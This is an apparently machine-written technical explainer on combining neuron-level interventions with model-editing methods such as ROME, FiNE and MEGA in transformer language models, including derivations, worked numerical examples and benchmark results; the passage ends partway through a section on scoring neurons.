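# Combining neuron-level interventions with model editing in language models

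## What is a neuron, and what does it mean to edit a model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. Researchers who want to change one thing about a trained model, such as an outdated fact or a habit of repeating itself, can use two kinds of tools. Neuron-level interventions alter chosen neurons, which are small units inside the network. Model editing aims to change a specified output while keeping other outputs the same, usually by altering weights. The two overlap because researchers can limit an edit to a few neurons, hoping to disturb less of the rest of the model.

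### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities.

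The MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the output of such a layer is a weighted sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ(h) vᵢ

Here h is the layer's input vector, and the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. The activation aᵢ(h) is a single number that depends on h, while the output vector vᵢ is a list of weights that stays the same for every input. For example, if a neuron has the output vector (2, −1) and its activation on some input is 0.5, it adds (1, −0.5) to the residual stream.

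A neuron's output vector directly affects the model's prediction, and researchers can read that effect off the weights. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, multiplied output vectors by the unembedding to see which tokens each one promotes. One neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". If we ignore the model's normalisation steps, a neuron multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by exp(aᵢ s), where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and s is the score its output vector gives the token. With a score of 0.7 and an activation of 2, "coffee" becomes about four times as probable relative to a token with a score of zero. Later layers also use the neuron's output, so this direct effect is only part of its influence.

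A single neuron rarely determines a model's prediction. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its neurons. Newer models have many more neurons. GPT-2's smallest version has about 36,000, while Gemma 4 E4B, a small model that Google released in 2026, has 430,080.

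Current models also compute activations differently. In older designs the activation came from one set of input weights, often followed by a function (ReLU) that turns negative values into zero, so a neuron could add its output vector or do nothing. Llama, OLMo and Gemma models use gated neurons instead. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, a gated neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results:

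aᵢ = Swish(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h)

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, and so can the activation. The same neuron therefore adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others, so turning a neuron "up" can make its favoured tokens less likely. The sum over neurons still holds, but aᵢ is now the whole gated product. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines a neuron this way, as one coordinate of the input to the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that stores the output vectors.

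### Ways to intervene on a neuron

A neuron contributes the product aᵢvᵢ, so an intervention can change either the number aᵢ or the vector vᵢ. Researchers usually change aᵢ while the model runs, and the change ends when they switch it off. Changing vᵢ alters the model's weights, so the change persists.

| Intervention | Contribution afterwards | Temporary or permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the neuron | 0 | Either: zero the activation at run time, or zero the stored vector |
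| Scale it by a factor c | c aᵢ vᵢ | Either: multiply the activation, or the stored vector |
| Set the activation to a value c | c vᵢ | Temporary |
| Clamp the activation to a floor c | max(aᵢ, c) vᵢ | Temporary |
| Add the output vector c times over | (aᵢ + c) vᵢ | Temporary |
| Rewrite the output vector | aᵢ vᵢ′ | Permanent |

The usual test of whether a neuron matters is zero ablation, which sets its activation to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. If an activation is near 4 on almost every input, zeroing it removes a near-constant that later layers may depend on, and the resulting damage reveals little about the neuron's particular role. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's average. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* uses both methods, and also substitutes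 the activation from another prompt. It makes each change only at the last token of the prompt, which is a much smaller intervention than changing every token.

Researchers can also raise or lower a neuron's activation. *H-Neurons* (2025), a study of neurons associated with false answers, multiplies activations by factors from 0 to 3. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) scales, shifts and clamps neurons to change the emotion in generated speech. It changes only the gate value, before that value is multiplied by a second factor to produce the activation. Adding a constant to the gate value does not add a constant amount of the output vector, because the second factor varies with the input, so "adding to a neuron" can mean different operations in different papers.

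In an early experiment from 2022, Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 produce less toxic text by changing the activations of ten neurons, but the model also became worse at predicting text. They hand-picked neurons whose output vectors favour words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity score lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the choice of neurons made a large difference. The hand-picked set also raised the model's perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

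Permanent versions store the change in the weights. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which can get stuck repeating themselves when they write lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, one model gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 onwards. The researchers multiplied chosen neurons' output vectors by zero to remove them, by a positive number to strengthen or weaken them, or by a negative number to turn a push towards looping into a push away from it. In the smallest model, reversing one neuron ended the loops on the prompts used to choose it. On new prompts and random seeds, loops across all four models fell from 46 in 384 outputs to 12. One of the four is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and in that model the researchers disabled three experts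 instead of single neurons.

Scaling keeps the direction of the output vector or reverses it. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead replace the vector, because one neuron may serve several purposes (superposition) and zeroing it would then remove them all. With a new output vector, the neuron has the same activation as before for any given layer input but writes something different. However, the new vector applies wherever the neuron is active, including in texts unrelated to the edit.

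Steering, a common alternative, bypasses neurons and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, object that this treats every token and component alike. They instead change the output weights of selected neurons and attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer), so that the effect grows and shrinks with the neuron's activation. A weight edit also needs no extra code at run time and, according to *SALVE* (2025), gives consistent behaviour whenever the edited model is used.

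### Editing one fact

Most research on model editing concerns facts, which are usually written as triples of subject, relation and object. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, use the example (the Olympic Games, next host city, Tokyo). A model trained on text written before the Tokyo Games completes "The next host city of the Olympic Games is" with "Tokyo". The edit replaces the object with Los Angeles, and the edited model should then complete the sentence with "Los Angeles". An editor may also want to insert a new fact or erase an old one.

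*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes the aim as getting a model to adopt new facts without retraining it from scratch or erasing unrelated abilities. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with its own benchmark, more formally requires the model's output to change for the edited piece of knowledge and stay identical for every other piece. Taken literally, that requirement is too strict, because an edit can change the correct answers to related questions. For example, if a model is edited to say that the next Games are in Los Angeles, its answer to "In which country are the next Games?" should change to the United States. In practice, the people who write the test questions decide which other answers should change and which should not.

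Fine-tuning, the older way to update a model, continues training on new examples, typically to improve a whole task or style of response. The basic procedure does nothing to protect what the examples don't cover. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on single facts, it learned 64.2% of them and kept its earlier answer to only 4.4% of the questions about the same subjects' other attributes. Fine-tuning and editing overlap, however. The survey's best all-round method on Llama-2-7B-chat was a restricted form of fine-tuning that trains one MLP layer, and only on the words of the new answer. On a set of recent facts, it installed all of them and left 64% of unrelated answers unchanged. ROME, a widely used editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP layer's output matrix, installed 97% and left 55% unchanged. Editing differs from fine-tuning mainly in that it aims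 to change one thing and its users routinely check whether anything else changed.

A user can also state the new fact in the prompt. The survey's prompting baseline puts "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the new fact lasts only while the sentence remains in the prompt. In tests by Pan and colleagues, a version that adds retrieved examples of how to apply a new fact produced the new answer every time on GPT-J. It also correctly answered 61.5% of the questions that required reasoning from the new fact, compared with 29.2% for ROME. On Llama 3, however, it produced the new answer only 61.8% of the time.

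### How researchers score an edit

Four measures recur throughout this literature. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) still uses them, but splits the first into two.

Edit success is the fraction of test prompts for which the edited model's most probable answer is the new object. For the Olympic edit, the prompt is "What is the next host city of the Olympic Games?" and the answer should be Los Angeles. The survey also counts paraphrases of the prompt in this score, while *Golden Layers* scores them separately. Some papers use an easier criterion, under which an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one. *SUIT* (2025) contrasts this with requiring the model to generate the new answer. Under the easier criterion, an edit passes if the model gives Los Angeles 2%, the old answer Tokyo 1% and Paris 60%, even though the model's most probable answer is Paris.

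Portability is the same fraction, measured on questions that use other names for the subject or ask about consequences of the new fact. Pan and colleagues suggest "Is the next Olympic Games hosted in Tokyo?", which the edited model should answer with no. The consequences include reversed relations (which event will Los Angeles host next?) and conclusions that need a second fact, such as which country Los Angeles is in. In the survey's experiments, every method did poorly on portability compared with edit success.

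Locality is the share of questions outside the edit's target that the model answers the same way before and after the edit. For example, after an edit to another fact about the Olympic Games, "How often are the Olympic Games held?" should still get "every four years". Locality measured on other facts about the edited subject, as in this example, is called relation specificity. These facts are usually the hardest to preserve because the prompt names the subject that the edit has just linked to a new answer. Locality compares the model's answers with its earlier answers, not with the correct ones, so an unchanged wrong answer counts in the edit's favour.

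Locality also doesn't measure changes that leave the top answer the same. If the model's confidence in "every four years" dropped from 95% to 55%, the score would stay perfect. Some researchers, including Hakimi and colleagues, therefore use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of each token's old probability divided by its new one, then averages these values, weighted by the old probabilities. It equals zero only if no probability has changed.

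A high locality score is uninformative if the edit failed, because an edit that does nothing leaves every answer unchanged and scores 100%. Knowledge Neurons, an early method that picks neurons by a gradient-based score and changes their output weights, shows a similar problem in tests by Pan and colleagues. On GPT-J, its relation specificity, a measure of locality, was 80.2%, more than twice ROME's 37.4%. But its edit success was 18.1%, lower than the unedited model's 21.5% on the same prompts. The method changed about a fifth of the answers it should have left alone and failed to install the new facts. Pan and colleagues print such locality figures in grey and treat them as invalid.

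Fluency measures whether the edited model can still write. The researcher gives the model an open request, such as "Tell me about the Olympic Games", counts how often each sequence of two or three words appears in the reply, and computes the entropy of those frequencies. The entropy falls as the reply becomes more repetitive. A typical failure repeats a phrase, as in "Los Angeles Los Angeles Los Angeles". On Pan and colleagues' scale, unedited GPT-J scores 612 and the fine-tuned version scores 304. Varied nonsense would also score well, which is one reason to measure perplexity on ordinary text too.

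## How does changing a neuron relate to editing a weight matrix?

Rewriting one neuron and installing a fact with ROME both add a small matrix to the same weights. To see this, collect the activations of every neuron in an MLP layer into one vector, k, and set their output vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, W. The sum over neurons then becomes a single multiplication:

MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ(h) vᵢ = Wk

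Researchers who edit models call k the key. Replacing the output weights W with W + ΔW changes the layer's output by ΔWk on an input with key k. Ideally, ΔWk equals a chosen vector on the target input and stays near zero on every other input. Both ROME and a single-neuron edit can produce the chosen vector exactly on the target, but they affect other inputs differently.

### How causal tracing picks a layer

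ROME changes one MLP layer, so the user has to choose which one. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME together with causal tracing, an experiment for finding where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer and note the probability of "Seattle".
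2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") and let the model continue. The probability of "Seattle" falls, and the size of the fall is the total effect.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the residual stream with the value saved from the clean run. The rise in probability over the corrupted run is the indirect effect of that state.

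Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter for the answer. Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which they expected because the model makes its prediction there.

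To separate the MLP layers from attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of only one type of layer at a time. Restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers 1.6. When they held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that those layers affect the answer through the MLP layers above them. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and output facts about it, and that attention in later layers copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

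Causal tracing identifies a token and a range of layers, but not individual neurons or, with ten-layer windows, a single MLP layer. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store a given fact, and in GPT-2 XL they edit layer 18, near the centre of the range. The decisive token can also vary in position, as it is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". The method also needs strong noise, which the researchers gave a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. With a third as much noise, the probability of the correct answer barely fell, leaving little to restore.

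### Deriving ROME

ROME needs a key that identifies the subject, an output that encodes the new fact, and an update that connects them.

The key, k*, is the vector of activations in the chosen layer at the subject's last token. These activations vary with the preceding text, so Meng and colleagues put short random texts before the subject and average the resulting vectors. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on their benchmark fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

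Gradient descent finds the desired output, v*. The weights stay fixed while it adjusts a vector that replaces the layer's output at that token, to make the new object probable, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. A second term in the objective penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.

Before the edit, the layer outputs Wk*. The necessary change is δ = v* − Wk*, and the update must satisfy ΔWk* = δ. Many matrices do. ROME uses the one that least disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text. Let K be a matrix whose columns are keys from such text. The problem is then:

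minimise ‖ΔWK‖² subject to ΔWk* = δ

Here ‖ΔWK‖² is the sum of the squared changes over all those keys. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives:

ΔW KKᵀ = Λk*ᵀ

Write C for KKᵀ. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹ on the right, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the form of the update:

ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

This update must turn k* into δ, which fixes Λ:

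Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Meng and colleagues instead assume that W is already the best least-squares map from the old keys to their outputs, and look for the best map that also sends k* to v*. Under that assumption, the two problems have the same solution.

The diagonal entries of C measure how strongly each neuron in the layer is active on ordinary text, and the other entries measure which neurons are active together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia, sampled from all positions, not just subjects' names, because the edited weights act on every token. Without C, ROME would distribute the change in proportion to each neuron's activation in k*. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the change away from neurons that are strongly active on other text.

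ROME's update is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. It adds the same vector Λ to each neuron's output vector, scaled by that neuron's entry in C⁻¹k*. ROME therefore changes the output vectors of nearly all neurons in the layer, all along one direction. It identifies a memory by the whole pattern of activations. Meng and colleagues note that this differs from the view of Geva and colleagues, who treat each neuron as a separate memory entry.

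On another input, with key k', the edit changes the layer's output by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk', which is the spillover. The spillover is small if k' has little in common with k*, and it equals the full δ if the two keys are the same.

Different prompts often have identical keys. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activations at "Needle" cannot depend on the words that follow. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was built in" therefore have the same key at that token, and the edited layer writes the same new vector for both. Only later layers can make the two answers differ. This probably explains much of ROME's low relation specificity in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

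Other subjects have different keys, and ROME preserves facts about them better. In CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts by Meng and colleagues, each edit comes with prompts about other subjects that share the old answer. GPT-2 XL rated the old answer above the new one on 78.1% of these prompts before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. Other facts about the edited subject are more likely to change. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

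### Rewriting one neuron

Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Adding a vector z to neuron i's output vector is the update:

ΔW = z eᵢᵀ

The edit adds z to column i of the weight matrix and leaves the other columns unchanged. On an input with key k', this changes the output by z times the neuron's activation, z k'ᵢ. To produce δ on the target, we need z = δ/k*ᵢ, so z must be large if the neuron is weakly active on k*. If its activation is zero, changing column i has no effect on the output for k*.

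This update also has rank one, as Hakimi and colleagues point out about their own edits to output vectors. Sun and colleagues break any rank-one edit into the direction it writes, the input direction that triggers it, and its size. ROME and a single-neuron edit can write the same direction, but their triggers differ. ROME's trigger is C⁻¹k*, a weighted mix of the layer's activations, while a neuron edit's trigger is a single activation. The choice of neuron therefore determines which other inputs the edit affects.

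Some run-time interventions are equivalent to neuron edits. Multiplying a neuron's activation by s has the same effect as multiplying its output vector vᵢ by s, which is the same as adding z = (s − 1)vᵢ to that vector. Zero ablation uses s = 0, so z = −vᵢ, and reversing a neuron uses s = −1, so z = −2vᵢ.

Adding a constant c to the activation is different, because the neuron then contributes an extra c vᵢ whatever the input. No ΔW can do this, because ΔWk would have to equal c vᵢ for every key k, and doubling k doubles ΔWk but leaves c vᵢ unchanged. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, likewise write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". They can build scaling into the weights by replacing W with W + a ddᵀW, which scales a direction d in everything the layer writes. However, scaling can only strengthen what is already present,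 so multiplying a neuron's activation by ten does nothing if the activation is zero.

A constant can still become permanent if the layer has a bias, a fixed vector that it adds to its output. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) shows that any run-time rule of the form x → Mx + b, applied to a linear layer's output, folds exactly into that layer. The weights W become MW, and the bias becomes M times the old bias plus b. If M is the identity matrix, the rule only adds a constant, so only the bias changes. Llama's MLP layers have no bias, so an editor would have to add one.

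| Run-time intervention on neuron i | Add to its output vector | Add to the layer's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the activation | −vᵢ | nothing |
| Multiply it by s | (s − 1)vᵢ | nothing |
| Add a constant c | nothing | c vᵢ |
| Set it to a constant c | −vᵢ | c vᵢ |
| Clamp it to a floor c | no equivalent | no equivalent |

Clamping has no equivalent weight edit because it treats activations above and below the floor differently, which a linear layer cannot do. The other conversions hold only if the intervention acts at every token, so an intervention only at the last token of the prompt has no equivalent weight edit either.

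Where the intervention acts in the block also matters. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared small changes to an MLP layer's input with small changes to its weights. Shifting the input can act like changing the weights that compute the activations, but it misses the term ΔWk, which comes from changing the output vectors. An intervention that imitates ROME therefore has to act on the layer's output or later.

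### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons and C is the identity matrix, which means the neurons are equally active and uncorrelated on ordinary text. The target key is k* = (2, 1, 0), and the edit must change the output for that key by δ.

For ROME, C⁻¹k* is k*. The dot product of k* with itself is 2² + 1² = 5, so Λ = δ/5 and the three output vectors change by 0.4δ, 0.2δ and 0. To make the same edit with neuron 1 alone, we add δ/2 to its output vector, because its activation is 2. With neuron 2 alone, we add δ, because its activation is 1. We cannot make the edit with neuron 3 alone, because its activation is zero.

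Now consider two other inputs, with keys k' = (0, 1, 2) and k'' = (2, 0, 2). Ideally, neither output would change.

| Edit | Size of update (δ = 1) | Spillover on k' | Spillover on k'' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.45 | 0.2δ | 0.8δ |
| Neuron 1 only | 0.5 | 0 | δ |
| Neuron 2 only | 1 | δ | 0 |

The size of an edit is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. Editing neuron 1 alone changes fewer weights than ROME, but the edit is larger. It doesn't change the output for k', but it changes the output for k'' more than ROME does. An edit that changes fewer weights therefore isn't necessarily smaller or more local.

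A single-neuron edit that produces the same δ on k* cannot have less average squared spillover than ROME. ROME minimises the total squared spillover over the keys that went into C, subject to producing δ on k*, and a single-neuron edit with z = δ/k*ᵢ meets the same condition. It can match ROME only if C⁻¹k* has just one non-zero entry. A neuron edit can do better than ROME only by using a different δ, or on inputs that make up a small part of the sample. Those inputs matter in practice, because questions about the edited subject are a tiny fraction of Wikipedia's text.

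To see the effect of C, suppose neuron 1's average squared activation on ordinary text is 4, while the other two stay at 1. ROME now changes the three output vectors by 0.25δ, 0.5δ and 0. Neuron 2 now gets the larger change, although neuron 1 is twice as active on the target. The average squared spillover is 0.5, in units of the squared length of δ, compared with 1 for an edit to either neuron alone. The update's size is 0.56 times the length of δ, compared with 0.5 for editing neuron 1 alone, so ROME is not always the smaller edit when C differs from the identity.

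Spreading an edit across neurons also allows spillover to cancel. In the earlier case where C is the identity, changing the output vectors by 5/12 δ, 1/6 δ and −1/12 δ still gives δ on k*. The spillover on k' is exactly zero, because neuron 3 cancels what neuron 2 adds, and the spillover on k'' is 0.67δ. Although this edit changes all three neurons, its size is only 0.46, smaller than the edit to neuron 1. It is also just as local on k' and more local on k''. AlphaEdit, a later method, builds on this idea by restricting each update to directions that leave a set of preserved keys unaffected, as *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains.

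Because gated neurons can have negative activations, the spillover can also change sign. If neuron 1 has activation −2 on another input, the single-neuron edit adds −δ and pushes the model away from the new answer.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tests this comparison by editing the output weights of one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small. It compares a small trained update with edits triggered by one learned unit, by a random unit and by the full target activation, which is ROME with C as the identity. The edit triggered by the full activation gave the best trade-off between changing the target and leaving unrelated inputs alone. This result is only suggestive, because the learned units came from decomposing the weight matrix and are not individual neurons, and because the experiment covers a single layer of a small, old model.

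The algebra is exact for the edited layer, but it does not determine the model's final output, because later layers transform the change nonlinearly. A spillover of 0.8δ might leave the top answer unchanged on one prompt but change it on another where two answers were already close.

### Three ways to combine the approaches

Researchers have combined neuron-level methods with model editing in three main ways. The simplest is to score the neurons and edit only the highest-scoring ones. Pan and colleagues' method, FiNE, scores neurons by how much they contribute to the current answer and adds a learned vector to each chosen neuron's output vector. Hakimi and colleagues edit output vectors in a similar way to stop a model from reciting memorised text.

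Sun and colleagues start from a steering vector, the average difference between a layer's outputs when the model shows a behaviour and when it does not. They score each neuron by the cosine between this vector and the neuron's average contribution. They leave a neuron unedited if the absolute value of its score is below a threshold, and edit the others in proportion to how far that value exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a neuron scoring 0.5 gets three times the edit of a neuron scoring 0.3.

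This score does not depend on the size of a neuron's average activation. The neuron's average contribution is its output vector times its average activation, and cosine similarity ignores length, so the score depends only on the sign of the average activation and the angle between the output vector and the vector it is compared with. A neuron that is almost always near zero can therefore score as highly as one that is constantly active.

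Another way is to use a mask to restrict a standard editing method's update to chosen neurons. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) ranks neurons by the absolute value of their activations on the fact. It selects neurons from the highest down until they account for a set share of the total absolute activation, then updates only their weights. In the worked example, the absolute activations are 2, 1 and 0, so a share of 60% selects only neuron 1, and a share of 80% selects neurons 1 and 2.

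*MEMLA* (2024), a method for editing facts in several languages, applies masks to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns an update as the product of two thin matrices. One type of mask covers language-specific neurons, and the other covers language-independent neurons.

The result depends on whether we select neurons before or after solving for the update. If we compute ROME's update in the worked example and then delete neuron 2's part, neuron 1 keeps its 0.4δ. The output on k* then changes by only 0.8δ, and the edit may fail. If we select neuron 1 first and then solve for the update, neuron 1 gets 0.5δ and the output changes by the full δ. An advantage of selecting the most active neurons is that they need the smallest changes to their output vectors. But a neuron's activation on the target doesn't indicate how active it is on other inputs, which C measures.

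The third approach uses a run-time intervention alongside the weight edit or in its place. Adila and colleagues explain that using both could help because only a combination can separately adjust the residual stream before an MLP layer, x, and the layer's output, F(x). Changing the layer's output weights alters F(x) but not x. A linear intervention after the block acts on the sum x + F(x), so it changes both together.

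When Adila and colleagues trained both components at once, the two learned nearly the same thing and gained little. Adding a constraint that kept them different made the combination outperform the better component alone by up to 3.8%. The experiments adapted models to whole tasks, so they did not test whether a combination changes a single fact more precisely.

### MEGA: imitating an edit at run time

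In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) studied what successful weight edits do inside a model. They then built MEGA, a method that reproduces the effect at run time without editing the weights.

They compared GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B before and after edits with ROME, fine-tuning, prompting with retrieved examples, and MEMIT. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), is a successor to ROME that spreads each update over several layers. For each attention and MLP layer, they measured how much adding its output to the residual stream raised the log-probability of the old answer and of the new one. They call this technique neuron-level knowledge attribution, but here it scores whole layers.

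All four methods produced a similar pattern. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old one. The MLP layers hardly promoted the new answer in GPT-2 XL and promoted it slightly in Llama 2.

ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights, so this pattern probably arises because Cao and colleagues took their scores at the last token of the prompt. ROME is designed to act at the subject's last token, and whatever it writes there can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. The pattern therefore fits the account of Meng and colleagues, in which MLP layers supply a fact and attention copies it, but it does not show that attention stores the edited fact.

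Other evidence suggests that edits override the old fact rather than erase it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that a single sparse mask, which switches off a small, fixed part of the edited model, reverses more than 70% of edits not used to find it. The mask removes excessive attention and keeps the MLP pathways that still encode the original fact. Applying the mask during editing reduced the edit success rate from 98% to 38%. Edits to quite different facts seem to depend on a shared mechanism.

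MEGA extends *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025), which steers activations only at the final layer. For each edit, MEGA collects activations from prompts that express the old fact and from prompts that produce the new answer. It compresses them to 512 dimensions and learns a linear map plus a constant that transforms the first set of activations into the second. While the model runs, MEGA applies the map where attention outputs enter the residual stream, across a range of middle and late layers. A scope detector switches the steering off when a prompt is too far from the edit's own prompts.

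Cao and colleagues tested the method on 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from Popular. Popular contains facts about well-known people and things, and it includes questions about the consequences of each edit.

| Share of prompts passed | ROME, GPT-2 XL | MEGA, GPT-2 XL | ROME, Llama 2 | MEGA, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: edit success | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| CounterFact: paraphrases | 80% | 93% | 81% | 91% |
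| CounterFact: unrelated facts | 86% | 87% | 91% | 89% |
| CounterFact: new answer after a challenge | 36% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Popular: edit success | 96% | 80% | 99% | 82% |
| Popular: aliases of the subject | 53% | 64% | 73% | 64% |
| Popular: relation specificity | 27% | 32% | 53% | 33% |

MEGA's clearest advantage is that its edits still work when the prompt disputes them. The test prompt contains the new answer, an objection that it must be wrong, and a request to think again. After a ROME edit, the model usually stops giving the new answer, while MEGA keeps steering the model towards it as long as its detector classifies the prompt as in scope.

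On Popular, MEGA installs fewer facts than ROME in both models, and in Llama 2 it is much worse at preserving other facts about the same subject. It does better on questions that reach the edited subject through another fact, such as asking for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records after an edit to Prince's sibling. GPT-2 XL answers 45% of these correctly after MEGA edits and none after ROME edits. However, MEGA's training prompts for Popular include ten logical implications of each edit, and ROME receives nothing comparable.

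Cao and colleagues also steered parts of the model separately. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, steering where attention enters the residual stream installed 99% of CounterFact edits, while steering only the MLP outputs installed 3%. In Llama 2, steering only the MLP outputs installed none. Editing MLP weights can still work, as ROME shows. MEGA learns its map from activations at the last token of the prompt, where MLP outputs appear to contribute little to the new answer.

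In Llama 2, every component and layer range that Cao and colleagues reported scored 88.8% on unrelated facts, including the MLP-only versions that installed almost nothing. The scope detector was the one element these versions shared, so it probably accounts for most of MEGA's locality on that test. Restricting when an intervention acts can protect unrelated answers without making the intervention more selective. The low relation specificity on Popular fits this reading, because a question about Prince's mother is similar enough to one about his sibling to fall within the detector's range.

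## How are the neurons to edit chosen, and does location predict success?

Researchers choose which neurons to edit with a selector, a rule that scores every neuron on a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is". They then edit the neurons with the highest scores. Several experiments since 2023 have found that the usual ways of locating a fact are poor predictors of where an edit will succeed, although locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that high-scoring neurons are good places to edit.

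### Five ways to score a neuron

Suppose three neurons are active when a model completes the prompt with "Dublin". Neuron 1 has an activation of 4 on almost any text and has no effect on "Dublin". Neuron 2 has an activation of 1, and its output vector gives "Dublin" a score of 2. Neuron 3 also has an activation of 1 but gives "Dublin" a score of zero, though its output causes a later layer to promote "Dublin".

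The simplest selector is the activation aᵢ. It ranks neuron 1 first because it does not account for what a neuron writes or how active the neuron is on other text.

The direct contribution, which Pan and colleagues use in FiNE, multiplies the activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives the answer token t:

cᵢ = aᵢ × (W_u W)ₜᵢ

W_u is the unembedding and W holds the layer's output vectors. The three neurons score 0, 2 and 0, so this method selects neuron 2 and misses neuron 3. Pan and colleagues compute the score at the last token of the prompt, so it also misses neurons that act earlier, such as those that supply facts at the subject's last token. For each token of the answer, they take the highest-scoring neurons across all layers, then pool the results. They exclude the last few layers, where changes can damage the model's fluency.

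Integrated gradients can find both neurons. Let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when neuron i's activation is set to x. The score adds up the slope of P as the activation rises from zero to its actual value:

Attrᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αaᵢ) dα = P(aᵢ) − P(0)

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score equals the probability lost by zero ablation. An ordinary gradient, P′(aᵢ), can miss this loss. If "Dublin" has a probability of 99% with the neuron and 40% without it, the gradient at the actual activation may be close to zero, while the integrated score is 0.59. Integrated gradients also share the weaknesses of zero ablation. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

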